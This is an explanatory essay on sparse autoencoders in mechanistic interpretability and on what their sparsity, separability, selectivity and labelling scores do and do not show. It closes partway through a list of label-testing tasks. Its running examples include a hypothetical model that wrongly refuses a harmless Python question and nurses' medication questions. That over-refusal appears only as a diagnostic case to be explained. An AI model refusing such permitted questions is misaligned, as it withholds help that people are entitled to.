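# What clean, sparse or separable feature activations show about a neural network's representations

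## What is claimed when a feature is said to represent a concept?

Mechanistic interpretability studies which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and how those quantities produce its behaviour. Much of the field deals with features, which are units or directions inside the network that someone claims represent something, such as a language, a grammatical number or a harmful request. Engineers do not specify features in advance, so researchers search the trained network's computations for patterns that match concepts people can name. They often judge a candidate by whether it is inactive on most text and whether the passages that activate it are similar. How much this evidence is worth depends on what "represents" means, because the word covers several claims, and some can be true when others are false.

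### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Each position in the list is a dimension or, loosely, a neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The list that passes from layer to layer in this model has 512 positions, so the model's state at one token is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in this space is defined by a fixed weight for each neuron. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how far the point lies along that direction. A single neuron corresponds to the direction in which its own weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

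Some neurons come close to standing for a single concept, but many do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that both kinds can occur in the same layer. A concept might also be spread over many units, an idea that *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

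### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the network has more features to store than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more than 512 features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features, A, B and C, in directions 120 degrees apart, at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. When either A or B occurs alone at strength 1, the neuron on the vertical axis has an activation of 0.5, so that neuron responds to two unrelated features. Projecting the layer's activations onto A's direction distinguishes A better. A alone gives 1, while B or C alone gives −0.5, and the network can cut negative values to zero. But when A and B occur together, the projection onto each one's direction is 0.5 instead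 of 1, because each partly cancels the other.

Superposition therefore helps only if such collisions are uncommon. The features must be sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, and the network must tolerate some interference when they do collide.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random initialisation can also leave neurons polysemantic by chance, even when neurons outnumber features. The direct evidence for superposition comes mainly from very small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that superposition also occurs in real models, but expresses much less confidence that the tidy geometry it found will carry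 over.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model stores its features as overlapping directions and activates only a few at a time, it may be possible to recover them by looking for a dictionary of directions from which every activation can be rebuilt using a handful of entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. It takes in an activation vector *x* from the model under study and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

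*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

The vector *z* holds one activation for each unit, or latent, of the SAE. There are usually more latents than *x* has dimensions. Each row of the encoder matrix *E* is the direction that one latent responds to, and the bias *b* shifts the threshold at which it becomes active. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent's activation is either zero or positive. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of these directions, weighted by the activations in *z*, plus a constant *c*.

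Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the following loss small, on average, over many activations:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the summed strengths of the active latents, multiplied by the constant *λ*. A larger *λ* gives fewer or weaker firings and a worse reconstruction. Training has to fix the length of the decoder columns, because doubling a column and halving its latent's strength would otherwise shrink the penalty without changing *x̂* or making the SAE sparser. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses this version. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix, transposed, for encoder and decoder, and some later designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents.

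In the two-neuron example, an SAE with three latents pointing along A, B and C perfectly reconstructs any feature that occurs alone. When A and B occur together at full strength, their latents each fire at 0.5, and the SAE reconstructs the vector at only half its length.

The sparse autoencoder's training loss doesn't refer to concepts or to what the model does with its activations. Researchers label the latents after training. In the usual procedure, described in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), they collect passages on which a latent fires, one language model writes a description from those passages, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires on new text.

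### Five claims in one sentence

Researchers in neuroscience and neighbouring fields use "representation" for anything from a simple correlation with a stimulus to a full internal model of the world, as *What are we talking about?*, a paper on the term, points out. Work on SAEs has inherited the looseness. "This feature represents X" can mean any of the following:

- It fires only on X.
- It fires on all X.
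- It reflects something the model learned, and not only patterns in the data or in the dictionary.
- It is the model's own unit, and not one of many possible ways to cut up the same activations.
- The model uses it.

These claims need different evidence. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, but divide the claims somewhat differently. They set separate tests for a feature's description, its value for prediction, its role in the model's mechanism and its usefulness for control.

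In a hypothetical example, researchers train an SAE on a chat model and label one of its latents "harmful request". Of 10,000 test prompts, 500 contain a harmful request. The latent fires on 100 of the prompts, and 95 of those are harmful.

Precision is the share of a feature's firings in which the concept is present, here 95 out of 100. Sensitivity is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires, here 95 out of 500, or 19 per cent. The feature looks very accurate to anyone who inspects only its firings, yet it misses about four harmful requests in five. Perhaps it fires on requests about weapons, while other latents fire on requests about fraud and stalking. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found a latent that fires almost exclusively on apostrophes but misses some of them, because other latents fire on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". If a latent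 doesn't fire, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent or that the model has failed to register it.

A latent's precision depends partly on how common the concept is in the data. If real users send one harmful prompt in a thousand, and the latent fires at the same rates as before on harmful and harmless prompts, its precision falls from 95 to about 27 per cent, while its sensitivity stays at 19 per cent. Both measures also depend on how strong an activation has to be to count as a firing. The strongest activations of the apostrophe latent are nearly all on apostrophes, while the weaker ones include other punctuation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a similar pattern more broadly. Accuracy drops more sharply from the strongest firings to the weakest for all but the best-scoring latents, so showing only the top examples makes most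 latents look more accurate than they are.

Even if a latent fires on every harmful request in the test set and on nothing else, it may show nothing about what the model learned. If the harmful prompts share a vocabulary ("untraceable", "detonator") that the harmless ones lack, the distinction is already in the text, and any network that keeps different words apart will preserve it, whether or not training taught the network anything about harm. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues formally that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself does. The dictionary can also contribute to a clean result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose core components were frozen at random values, and found comparable interpretability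 scores. To support the claim that the model learned the concept, researchers need a comparison with a network or a dictionary that could not have learned it.

Even if the latent passes that comparison as well, the model may have no single variable for harmful requests. It might keep two, one for dangerous subjects and one for requests for instructions, and the SAE might have given their combination its own latent. The loss makes this quite likely. Suppose the two variables are A and B from the two-neuron example. To reconstruct "both at once" exactly, an SAE with a latent for each must activate both at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity term. A single latent pointing straight up, halfway between A and B, gives the same reconstruction at strength 1 and adds only 1. If the two variables often occur together, training will tend to favour the combined latent, which can have perfect precision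 and sensitivity for harmful requests even though the model has no single variable for them.

Lamsiyah and colleagues state more generally that a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that only one dictionary fits, and that correlated or nested factors can support substantially different dictionaries. The model's own units also may not be single directions. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that a network may contain several kinds of representational vehicle in several formats. If so, there is more than one right answer to what the model's own units are.

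Finally, the model might compute a single variable for harmful requests, and the latent might match it, but the model might still refuse for other reasons. The decision could depend on a few trigger phrases that an earlier layer detected, while the harmfulness variable only helps predict the tone of the next sentence, or does nothing. Only an intervention tests this directly. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe latent (removed its contribution during the model's computation), the prediction for the token "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to continue words like "let's".

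One of the five claims can hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, a model might refuse requests because of a latent that fires on both harmful requests and ordinary questions about medicine doses. The claim about use would hold even though the claim about precision fails. For someone who wants to know why the model refuses nurses' questions, this latent would be more important to find than a more precise one.

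### Information, use and the possibility of error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) gives a stricter account of what "represent" means. She turns conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests on a language model. She draws partly on Nicholas Shea's theory that representations are internal states that stand in some exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and that help the system perform a task. For activations to represent a property, Harding requires that they bear information about it, that the system use that information to perform its task, and that it be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

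She tests for information with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. If the probe does well on inputs it has not seen, the activations share information with the property. This mutual information is the uncertainty about the property minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. In the original version of the invented example, 5 per cent of prompts are harmful, so the initial uncertainty about whether a prompt is harmful is 0.286 bits. Knowing whether the latent fired removes about 0.04 bits, or 14 per cent. The latent provides very little information despite its 95 per cent precision because it does not fire on most harmful prompts.

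Harding tests whether a model uses information about a property by ablating that information. The ablation must make the property harder to recover from the activations by every method the later layers might plausibly use, and it must leave other properties unchanged. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has a 99-to-1 preference for "is" over "are" after "the man with the children". Removing the information about number should move that preference towards even odds. If the model switches to "was" instead, the ablation has damaged something else. Similarly, ablating a "harmful request" feature should make the model less certain whether to refuse, and garbled text would not be evidence that the model uses the feature to represent harmfulness.

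The least familiar of the three requirements is that a representation must be able to be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state cannot carry a falsehood, so carrying information is not enough to make error possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats this difficulty, known as Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, as one that any theory of representation has to face. If a brain state means whatever causes it, and foxes at dusk sometimes cause the "dog" state, then that state means "dog or fox at dusk" and is correct even when a fox causes it.

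The same puzzle arises for every false positive of a latent. Suppose a latent labelled "harmful request" fires on "How do I kill a Python process?" and the model refuses. Either the latent has misrepresented a harmless question as harmful, or it has correctly represented violent wording and its label is wrong. Both cases count equally against the latent's precision. Harding's test can sometimes separate them. Researchers shift the activation so that probes for harmfulness give the correct answer, leave everything else unchanged, including any information about wording, and check whether the output improves in the expected way. If the model now explains the command, the activation had misrepresented harmfulness. When two properties nearly always occur together in training, it may be impossible to change one without the other, and Harding accepts that it can then be indeterminate which of them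 the activations represent.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps criteria similar to information and use but finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. The criterion still seems worth keeping for judging individual features, if only because it requires whoever labels a feature to say which firings would count as mistakes.

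Harding's criteria do not settle all five claims. She applies them to the whole pattern of activations that a component produces over a task, because a single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. A layer could therefore meet all three criteria for representing harmfulness even if no single latent is the model's unit for that concept. She also offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

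### Whether a measure measures what its name says

Each claim needs its own evidence, so a sound score can still be used to support the wrong claim. In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if repeating it with another judge, another sample of text or another training run gives much the same result. It has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. A scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, but it gives the wrong weight. Gautam (2026) observes in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* that researchers on language models regularly use concepts such as "interpretability" without defining them. Without a definition, nobody can check a score's validity.

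The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's label to predict when the latent fires. The score looks fairly reliable. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, used GPT-5-mini as its judge and found that it matched human raters 97.3 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is the more cautious figure, because a match rate can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the other. Scores from GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the method under test.

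The score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. It is a roughly accurate measure of whether a label predicts when a feature fires. It is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found something the network learned, because SAEs with some parts frozen at random values score about as well as fully trained ones. Agreement between judges doesn't solve this problem.

Different measures of "interpretability" can change in opposite directions as an SAE gets more latents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* cites earlier results in which SAEs with more latents had more interpretable features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents to concepts that people had marked in images, then tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute.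 With more latents, the agreement between the latents and the changed attribute could get worse. These were image models, so the two findings do not contradict each other outright. But both measures are called interpretability, so a reader who sees only that word cannot tell whether adding latents should raise or lower it.

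## What do sparsity and separability scores measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers summarise them with scores. Some scores measure how few of an SAE's latents are active at once and how much of the original activation they reconstruct. Others measure how differently a single unit responds to different concepts, or how similar the inputs that activate it are. The meaning of a high score depends on the formula and is often narrower than the score's name suggests.

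### Sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Over *N* tokens,

L0 = (1/*N*) Σₜ (number of latents *j* with *z*ⱼ(*t*) > 0)

An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 116 activates about 0.7 per cent of its latents on an average token. L0 doesn't measure what the latents respond to. Randomly shuffling each latent's activations among the tokens would destroy every link with meaning but leave L0 unchanged. L0 is also an average, so a value of 116 could come from 116 latents that fire on every token and 16,268 that never fire.

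Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0. Because the formula measures only the size of errors, losing a direction that carries 1 per cent of the variance lowers the score by at most 0.01, even if later layers depend on that direction. An SAE can also score high when its latents match none of the model's true features.

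Loss recovered comes closer to the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs, define it as

(*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H*orig − *H*₀)

*H*orig is the model's ordinary loss when it predicts the next token. *H*\* is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, and *H*₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95 per cent, even though the extra loss of 0.4 raises the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing among, by about half. The score is high mainly because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much.

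These three numbers, even together, don't show that the latents mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 by having a separate latent for every activation vector. They regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, and their results support this. Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents form nested groups that must each reconstruct the activations on their own, had a worse trade-off than two simpler designs. But they did better than those designs on most of the tests of whether latents pick out and separate concepts. The models were small (Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M), but the result shows that SAEs can rank differently on the trade-off and on the concept tests.

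### Class selectivity

Researchers were scoring single units long before SAEs. In image classifiers, a common measure was class selectivity, which compares a unit's average response to the class that activates it most with its average response to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, use the index

SI = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest + *ε*)

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has an index of 0.8.

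Since the index is a ratio of averages, it doesn't depend on how often the unit fires. A unit that responds weakly to one dog in ten thousand, and to nothing else, scores almost exactly 1. Leavitt and Morcos mention this possibility. The index can also be low for an informative unit. A unit that always fires at strength 1 on five of ten classes, and never on the other five, separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only 0.38.

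*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several such measures on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Precision and a measure based on class averages overestimated how selective units were. The most selective units missed many examples of their class, fired on many examples of other classes, or both.

There was also a dispute about whether selective units matter to a network. Leavitt and Morcos recount that Morcos and others had found in 2018 that networks with more selective units did not generalise better, and sometimes generalised worse. Other researchers found that ablating selective units damaged accuracy on particular classes. Ablation cannot settle the matter, because a second unit may do the same job as the one removed, and because the rest of the network has learned to rely on whatever units it has. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity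 during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − *α* × (average selectivity)

A negative *α* lowers selectivity and a positive one raises it. In ResNet18, trained on small photographs from 200 classes, an *α* of −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its original level. In ResNet20, trained on a simpler set of ten classes, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and in ResNet18 accuracy eventually fell to about 25 per cent.

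Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the network had moved its selectivity from single neurons into directions that combine several neurons, where an SAE could find it. They searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The maximum they found also fell, though it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. So at least the earlier layers can work without class-selective neurons or class-selective directions.

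These experiments undermine the idea that selectivity is a sign of importance, but they don't show that a network doesn't use its selective units. They also measure selectivity only for the classes the network was trained to output. A unit that responds only to wheels would have a modest selectivity index, because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels.

### Jensen-Shannon separability

Averages discard most of what a unit does. A unit might average 5 on two concepts while its activations on one cluster tightly around 5 and those on the other are all either 0 or 10. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare the full distributions instead. If a unit's activations have the distributions *f*₁ to *f*ₖ on *k* concepts, and *M* is the average of those distributions, then

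JSD = *H*(*M*) − (1/*k*) Σ *H*(*f*ᵢ)

*D* = √(JSD / log₂ *k*)

*H* is entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the distributions are identical and log₂ *k* when none of them overlap, so *D* runs from 0 to 1. A layer's separability score is the average of *D* over its units.

When the *k* concepts are equally common, the divergence is the mutual information between the concept and the activation, so *D*² is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that one activation removes. For a unit with a score of 0.5, that share is a quarter.

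Fereidouni and colleagues computed the score for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and for four SAEs trained on it, using five labelled datasets. One, DBpedia, has encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes. The others cover parts of speech, news topics, emotions and named entities. The second column below is L0 divided by the number of latents.

| Units | Share active at once | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
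|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base neurons | nearly all | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16k latents, L0 285 | 1.7% | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16k latents, L0 116 | 0.7% | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65k latents, L0 197 | 0.3% | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65k latents, L0 93 | 0.14% | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

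Every SAE scores higher than the base neurons on every dataset. The same pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose neurons scored 0.436 on DBpedia while its SAE scored 0.718. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAEs are more monosemantic than the models they are trained on.

Separability is not the same as monosemanticity, however. A latent that fires at around 10 on sport, 20 on business, 30 on science and 40 on world news, with no overlap, would get a perfect score of 1 even though it responds to all four topics. A latent that fires on every sports story and on nothing else is clearly monosemantic, but it would score only 0.64 because it is inactive on the other three topics, so its activations don't distinguish between them. One of the clearly separable latents that Fereidouni and colleagues chose to examine somewhat resembles the first example. It fired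 at 62 on a business story about Microsoft and Dell, 50 on a sports story about doping and 62 on a report of a hurricane.

### How rarity inflates separability

Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a unit a *D* of 1 whenever all of its activations fall under a single concept. This corrects the oddity just described for the sports latent, but it also gives a *D* of 1 to any latent that fires only once in the whole dataset, since a single firing can only fall under one concept.

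A latent might fire on 1 per cent of one class and never on another, equally common class. The entropy of its activation is then 0.0808 bits on the first class and 0 on the second, an average of 0.0404 bits. Averaging the two distributions gives one that is zero 99.5 per cent of the time, with an entropy of 0.0454 bits. The divergence is 0.0454 − 0.0404 = 0.0050 bits, and *D* is its square root, about 0.07. Such a low score seems fair for a latent that almost never fires, but the rule gives the same latent a score of 1.

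A lot therefore depends on whether the zeros count as activations, which the paper does not state. Its appendix says that the later intervention experiments leave out any latent that fires on fewer than 10 per cent of a concept's inputs, because such sparse firing makes intervention meaningless. It mentions no such filter for the score.

The published averages are too high for the zeros to have counted in the ordinary way. In the SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 116, the average latent fires on 0.7 per cent of tokens. Even if each firing revealed the class with certainty, the latent would remove only about 0.7 per cent of the uncertainty, which gives a score of about 0.08 (the square root of 0.007). The reported average on DBpedia is 0.621. The tokens in the experiment may activate more latents than usual, but even several times more would leave the average far below 0.621. Either the score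 mostly compares the non-zero activations, or the special rule raises the scores of a large share of the latents to 1, or both.

If only non-zero activations count, the score no longer depends on how often a latent fires on each concept. The "harmful request" latent from the earlier example fires on 95 harmful prompts and 5 harmless ones. If all those firings have the same strength, the two distributions are identical and the score is 0, but without the five harmless firings it would be 1. Small samples make the score even less reliable. If a latent fires three times on each of two classes, the six activations will seldom have the same value. Unless researchers smooth the estimates heavily, the two classes will look separate even if the latent doesn't distinguish between them at all.

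Rare firing would produce much of the pattern in the table. On all five datasets, the SAE whose latents fire least often has the highest score, and the one whose latents fire most often has the lowest. On parts of speech and DBpedia, the score falls at every step as firing becomes more frequent. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute the trend to sparsity and capacity making concepts more distinct. This may be partly right, but the scores alone cannot distinguish that explanation from the arithmetic of rare events.

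### Does separability predict clean erasure?

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether higher separability has a practical benefit. They tried to erase one concept at a time from the last layer and measured how much more the model's accuracy and confidence fell on that concept than on the others, on average. They compared four SAEs with the base neurons on five datasets, using both measures, for a total of 40 comparisons.

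The bluntest method, full masking, sets the units that are most active on the concept to zero. The partial methods reduce activations by varying amounts. In the method that Fereidouni and colleagues introduce, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), each activation *x* that is not too far from a unit's average for the target concept becomes

*x* × (1 − *p*(concept | *x*))

APP removes almost all of an activation that is typical only of the target concept, but only a quarter of one that is equally typical of four concepts. AURA, an older method, reduces a unit's output by a fixed factor that depends on how well the unit detects the concept.

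| Erasure method | Comparisons in which SAEs beat base neurons |
|---|---|
| AURA | 40 of 40 |
| APP | 38 of 40 |
| Adaptive dampening | 29 of 40 |
| Range masking | 22 of 40 |
| Full masking | 19 of 40 |

On DBpedia, for example, APP produced a net accuracy drop of 0.113 on the base neurons, against 0.312 and 0.399 on the SAEs with separability scores of 0.621 and 0.680. The SAEs beat the base neurons in almost every comparison when the method is AURA or APP, which both consider how a unit responds to every concept. Adaptive dampening and range masking are also partial methods, but they use only the target concept's distribution, and with range masking the SAEs' advantage almost disappears.

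In the SAE with an L0 of 93, fully masking (zeroing) the latents for one part of speech cut accuracy by 0.676 on that part of speech and by the same amount on the others. This suggests that concepts still share many latents, since zeroing a concept's latents should be the cleanest way to erase it if each latent served only one concept. Another possible explanation is that full masking removed too much. The cut-off was apparently the top 30 per cent of units, which in an SAE could include most of the latents that fire at all on the dataset.

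Across both models, the separability score correlated with the net accuracy drop at 0.771 for the partial methods and 0.657 for full masking. This supports the score, but the correlation pools base neurons with SAE latents, so any other difference between the two groups contributes to it. The erasure tests also exclude the rarest latents, whose scores are most likely to be inflated. On the DeepSeek model, the SAE's selectivity came with a larger rise in perplexity. Erasing a part of speech with APP raised perplexity by 7.1 when applied to the SAE, compared with 0.27 when applied to the neurons.

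### Sparse probing

Separability averages over every unit in a layer. Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for its best units. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, researchers collect examples with and without the concept and compute, for each latent,

*d*ⱼ = (average of *z*ⱼ with the concept) − (average of *z*ⱼ without it)

Karvonen and colleagues keep the *k* latents with the largest differences, train a linear classifier on those latents alone, and report its accuracy. They focus on *k* = 1, which tests whether one latent is enough for the classification.

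Rare firing does not inflate this score, because the classifier has to label every example, including those on which the latent does not fire. The values below show how much the measures can differ for the "harmful request" latent, again assuming that it always fires at the same strength.

| Measure | Score of the "harmful request" latent |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.19 |
| Class selectivity | 0.99 |
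| Separability, zeros counted | 0.32 |
| Separability, zeros dropped | 0 |
| Sparse probing, half the prompts harmful | 0.59 |

A sparse-probing accuracy of 59 per cent is not much better than a coin toss. On the original prompts, of which 5 per cent are harmful, the same latent would reach 95.9 per cent, only 0.9 percentage points more than always answering "harmless".

Sparse probing covers only concepts that somebody has listed and labelled, so its score doesn't reflect anything else an SAE discovers. It also doesn't show how the chosen latent behaves outside the test set. For example, a latent that separates positive from negative film reviews might also fire on recipes, which a test set of film reviews would not reveal. Greater sparsity does not always raise the score. Karvonen and colleagues got their best single-latent probes from wide SAEs of the original ReLU design with an L0 above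 200, although that design did worse than the others on most of the remaining tests.

### How alike are the inputs?

Labels are expensive, and two recent scores do without them by measuring how alike the inputs are that activate a unit. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this for images. They rescale a unit's activations so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1. A separate image model, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity *s*ₙₘ between two vectors measures how alike the images are. The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

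MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but the paper describes a weighted average, and a rarely active unit could not reach the scores the paper reports if the sum were divided by the number of pairs. Suppose a unit fires at 1 and 0.8 on two parrots and at 0.2 on a ruler. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is 0.65.

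People broadly agree with the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 online workers the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Over 1,000 pairs, the majority chose the set from the higher-scoring unit 79 per cent of the time. When the two scores were less than 0.1 apart, they did so 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The study tests whether the score measures visual similarity, which is not quite the same as monosemanticity. For example, a unit for "things that come in pairs" would respond to shoes, cherries and twins and get a low score, even though it represents a single concept.

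In CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the original neurons averaged 0.01 and the latents of the better SAEs about 0.2. The neurons' average mostly reflects how the score is calculated. Every neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.02, at every layer. After rescaling, a neuron that is active on everything gives almost every image a substantial weight, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random images. A neuron whose strongest images were all parrots could still score 0.01. When Pach and colleagues replaced the encoder, DINOv2, with a version of CLIP, the same neurons averaged 0.48 and the SAE latents about 0.6.

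How rarely a latent fires also affects this score, and can raise or lower it. In SAEs with 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, the best latent scored 1.00 at every layer and the worst scored −0.10 or below. Both extremes would be expected if some latents fire on only a few images, which may be near-duplicates or have nothing in common. The average score was highest, at 0.37, when the SAE could use only one latent per image, but that SAE explained only 31 per cent of the variance. An SAE that could use 50 latents per image averaged 0.07 and explained 75 per cent.

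Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace the dependence on the encoder to its geometry. In some encoders all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so any two images look alike. The average similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in a model called BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3, and MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order. Their alternative, the Tversky score, needs no encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, where active means above that latent's average in training. For two images with the sets *A* and *B*, the similarity is

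|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A* ∩ *B*| + *α*|*A* \ *B*| + *β*|*B* \ *A*|)

which is the number of shared latents divided by that number plus the weighted numbers found in only one of the sets. Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1. Two images with ten active latents each, four of them shared, then have a similarity of 4/16, or 0.25. A latent's score is the average over pairs of images on which it is active, and a latent that is never active gets 0.

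The idea is that a latent for bird wings will tend to fire together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent will fire with different latents each time. But a latent for the colour red also fires with different latents each time, so its score will be low however reliably it detects red. The score also uses the SAE's own latents to evaluate the SAE, so latents that fire together for no meaningful reason raise one another's scores. As a safeguard, Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much the images' original activations vary.

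The formula also favours sparse SAEs, because any two images that activate a latent share at least that latent. The lowest possible similarity is 1/19, or 0.05, with ten active latents per image, and 1/127, or 0.008, with 64. With only one active latent per image, every latent that fires gets a perfect score of 1, regardless of what the images show.

Differences in sparsity complicate the evidence that the Tversky score predicts something useful. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on the latents of each of 18 SAEs per image model. They then deleted the latents the classifier relied on most for a given class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. When they deleted four latents, the drop in accuracy across the CLIP SAEs had a correlation of 0.86 with the average Tversky score and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.89. But the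 SAEs differed in how many latents they could use per image. When fewer latents are active, each carries more of the information, so deleting one lowers accuracy more. The lowest possible Tversky score is also higher. Sparsity alone could therefore produce some of the correlation, even if coherent latents were no easier to delete cleanly than incoherent ones.

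## Does the label describe what makes the feature fire?

Researchers can calculate most of these scores without knowing what any latent responds to. To claim that a latent represents harmful requests, they need a label. A label is a hypothesis about which texts make the latent fire, including texts nobody has looked at. Language models now write and test most labels. The results depend heavily on which examples the models are given, and a wrong label can easily get a good score.

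### How language models write and test labels

The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 to label neurons in the older model GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted it to SAEs and reduced the cost to about $200 per million latents. They ran two open models on 10 million tokens of text and, for each latent, collected 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fired. They marked the tokens that activated the latent and listed how strongly each one did so. Llama 3.1 70B then read the passages and wrote a short label. For example, one latent fired on phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

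Another language model then tests the label. It sees the label but not the activations, and does one of three tasks:

- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, it reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the latent anywhere.
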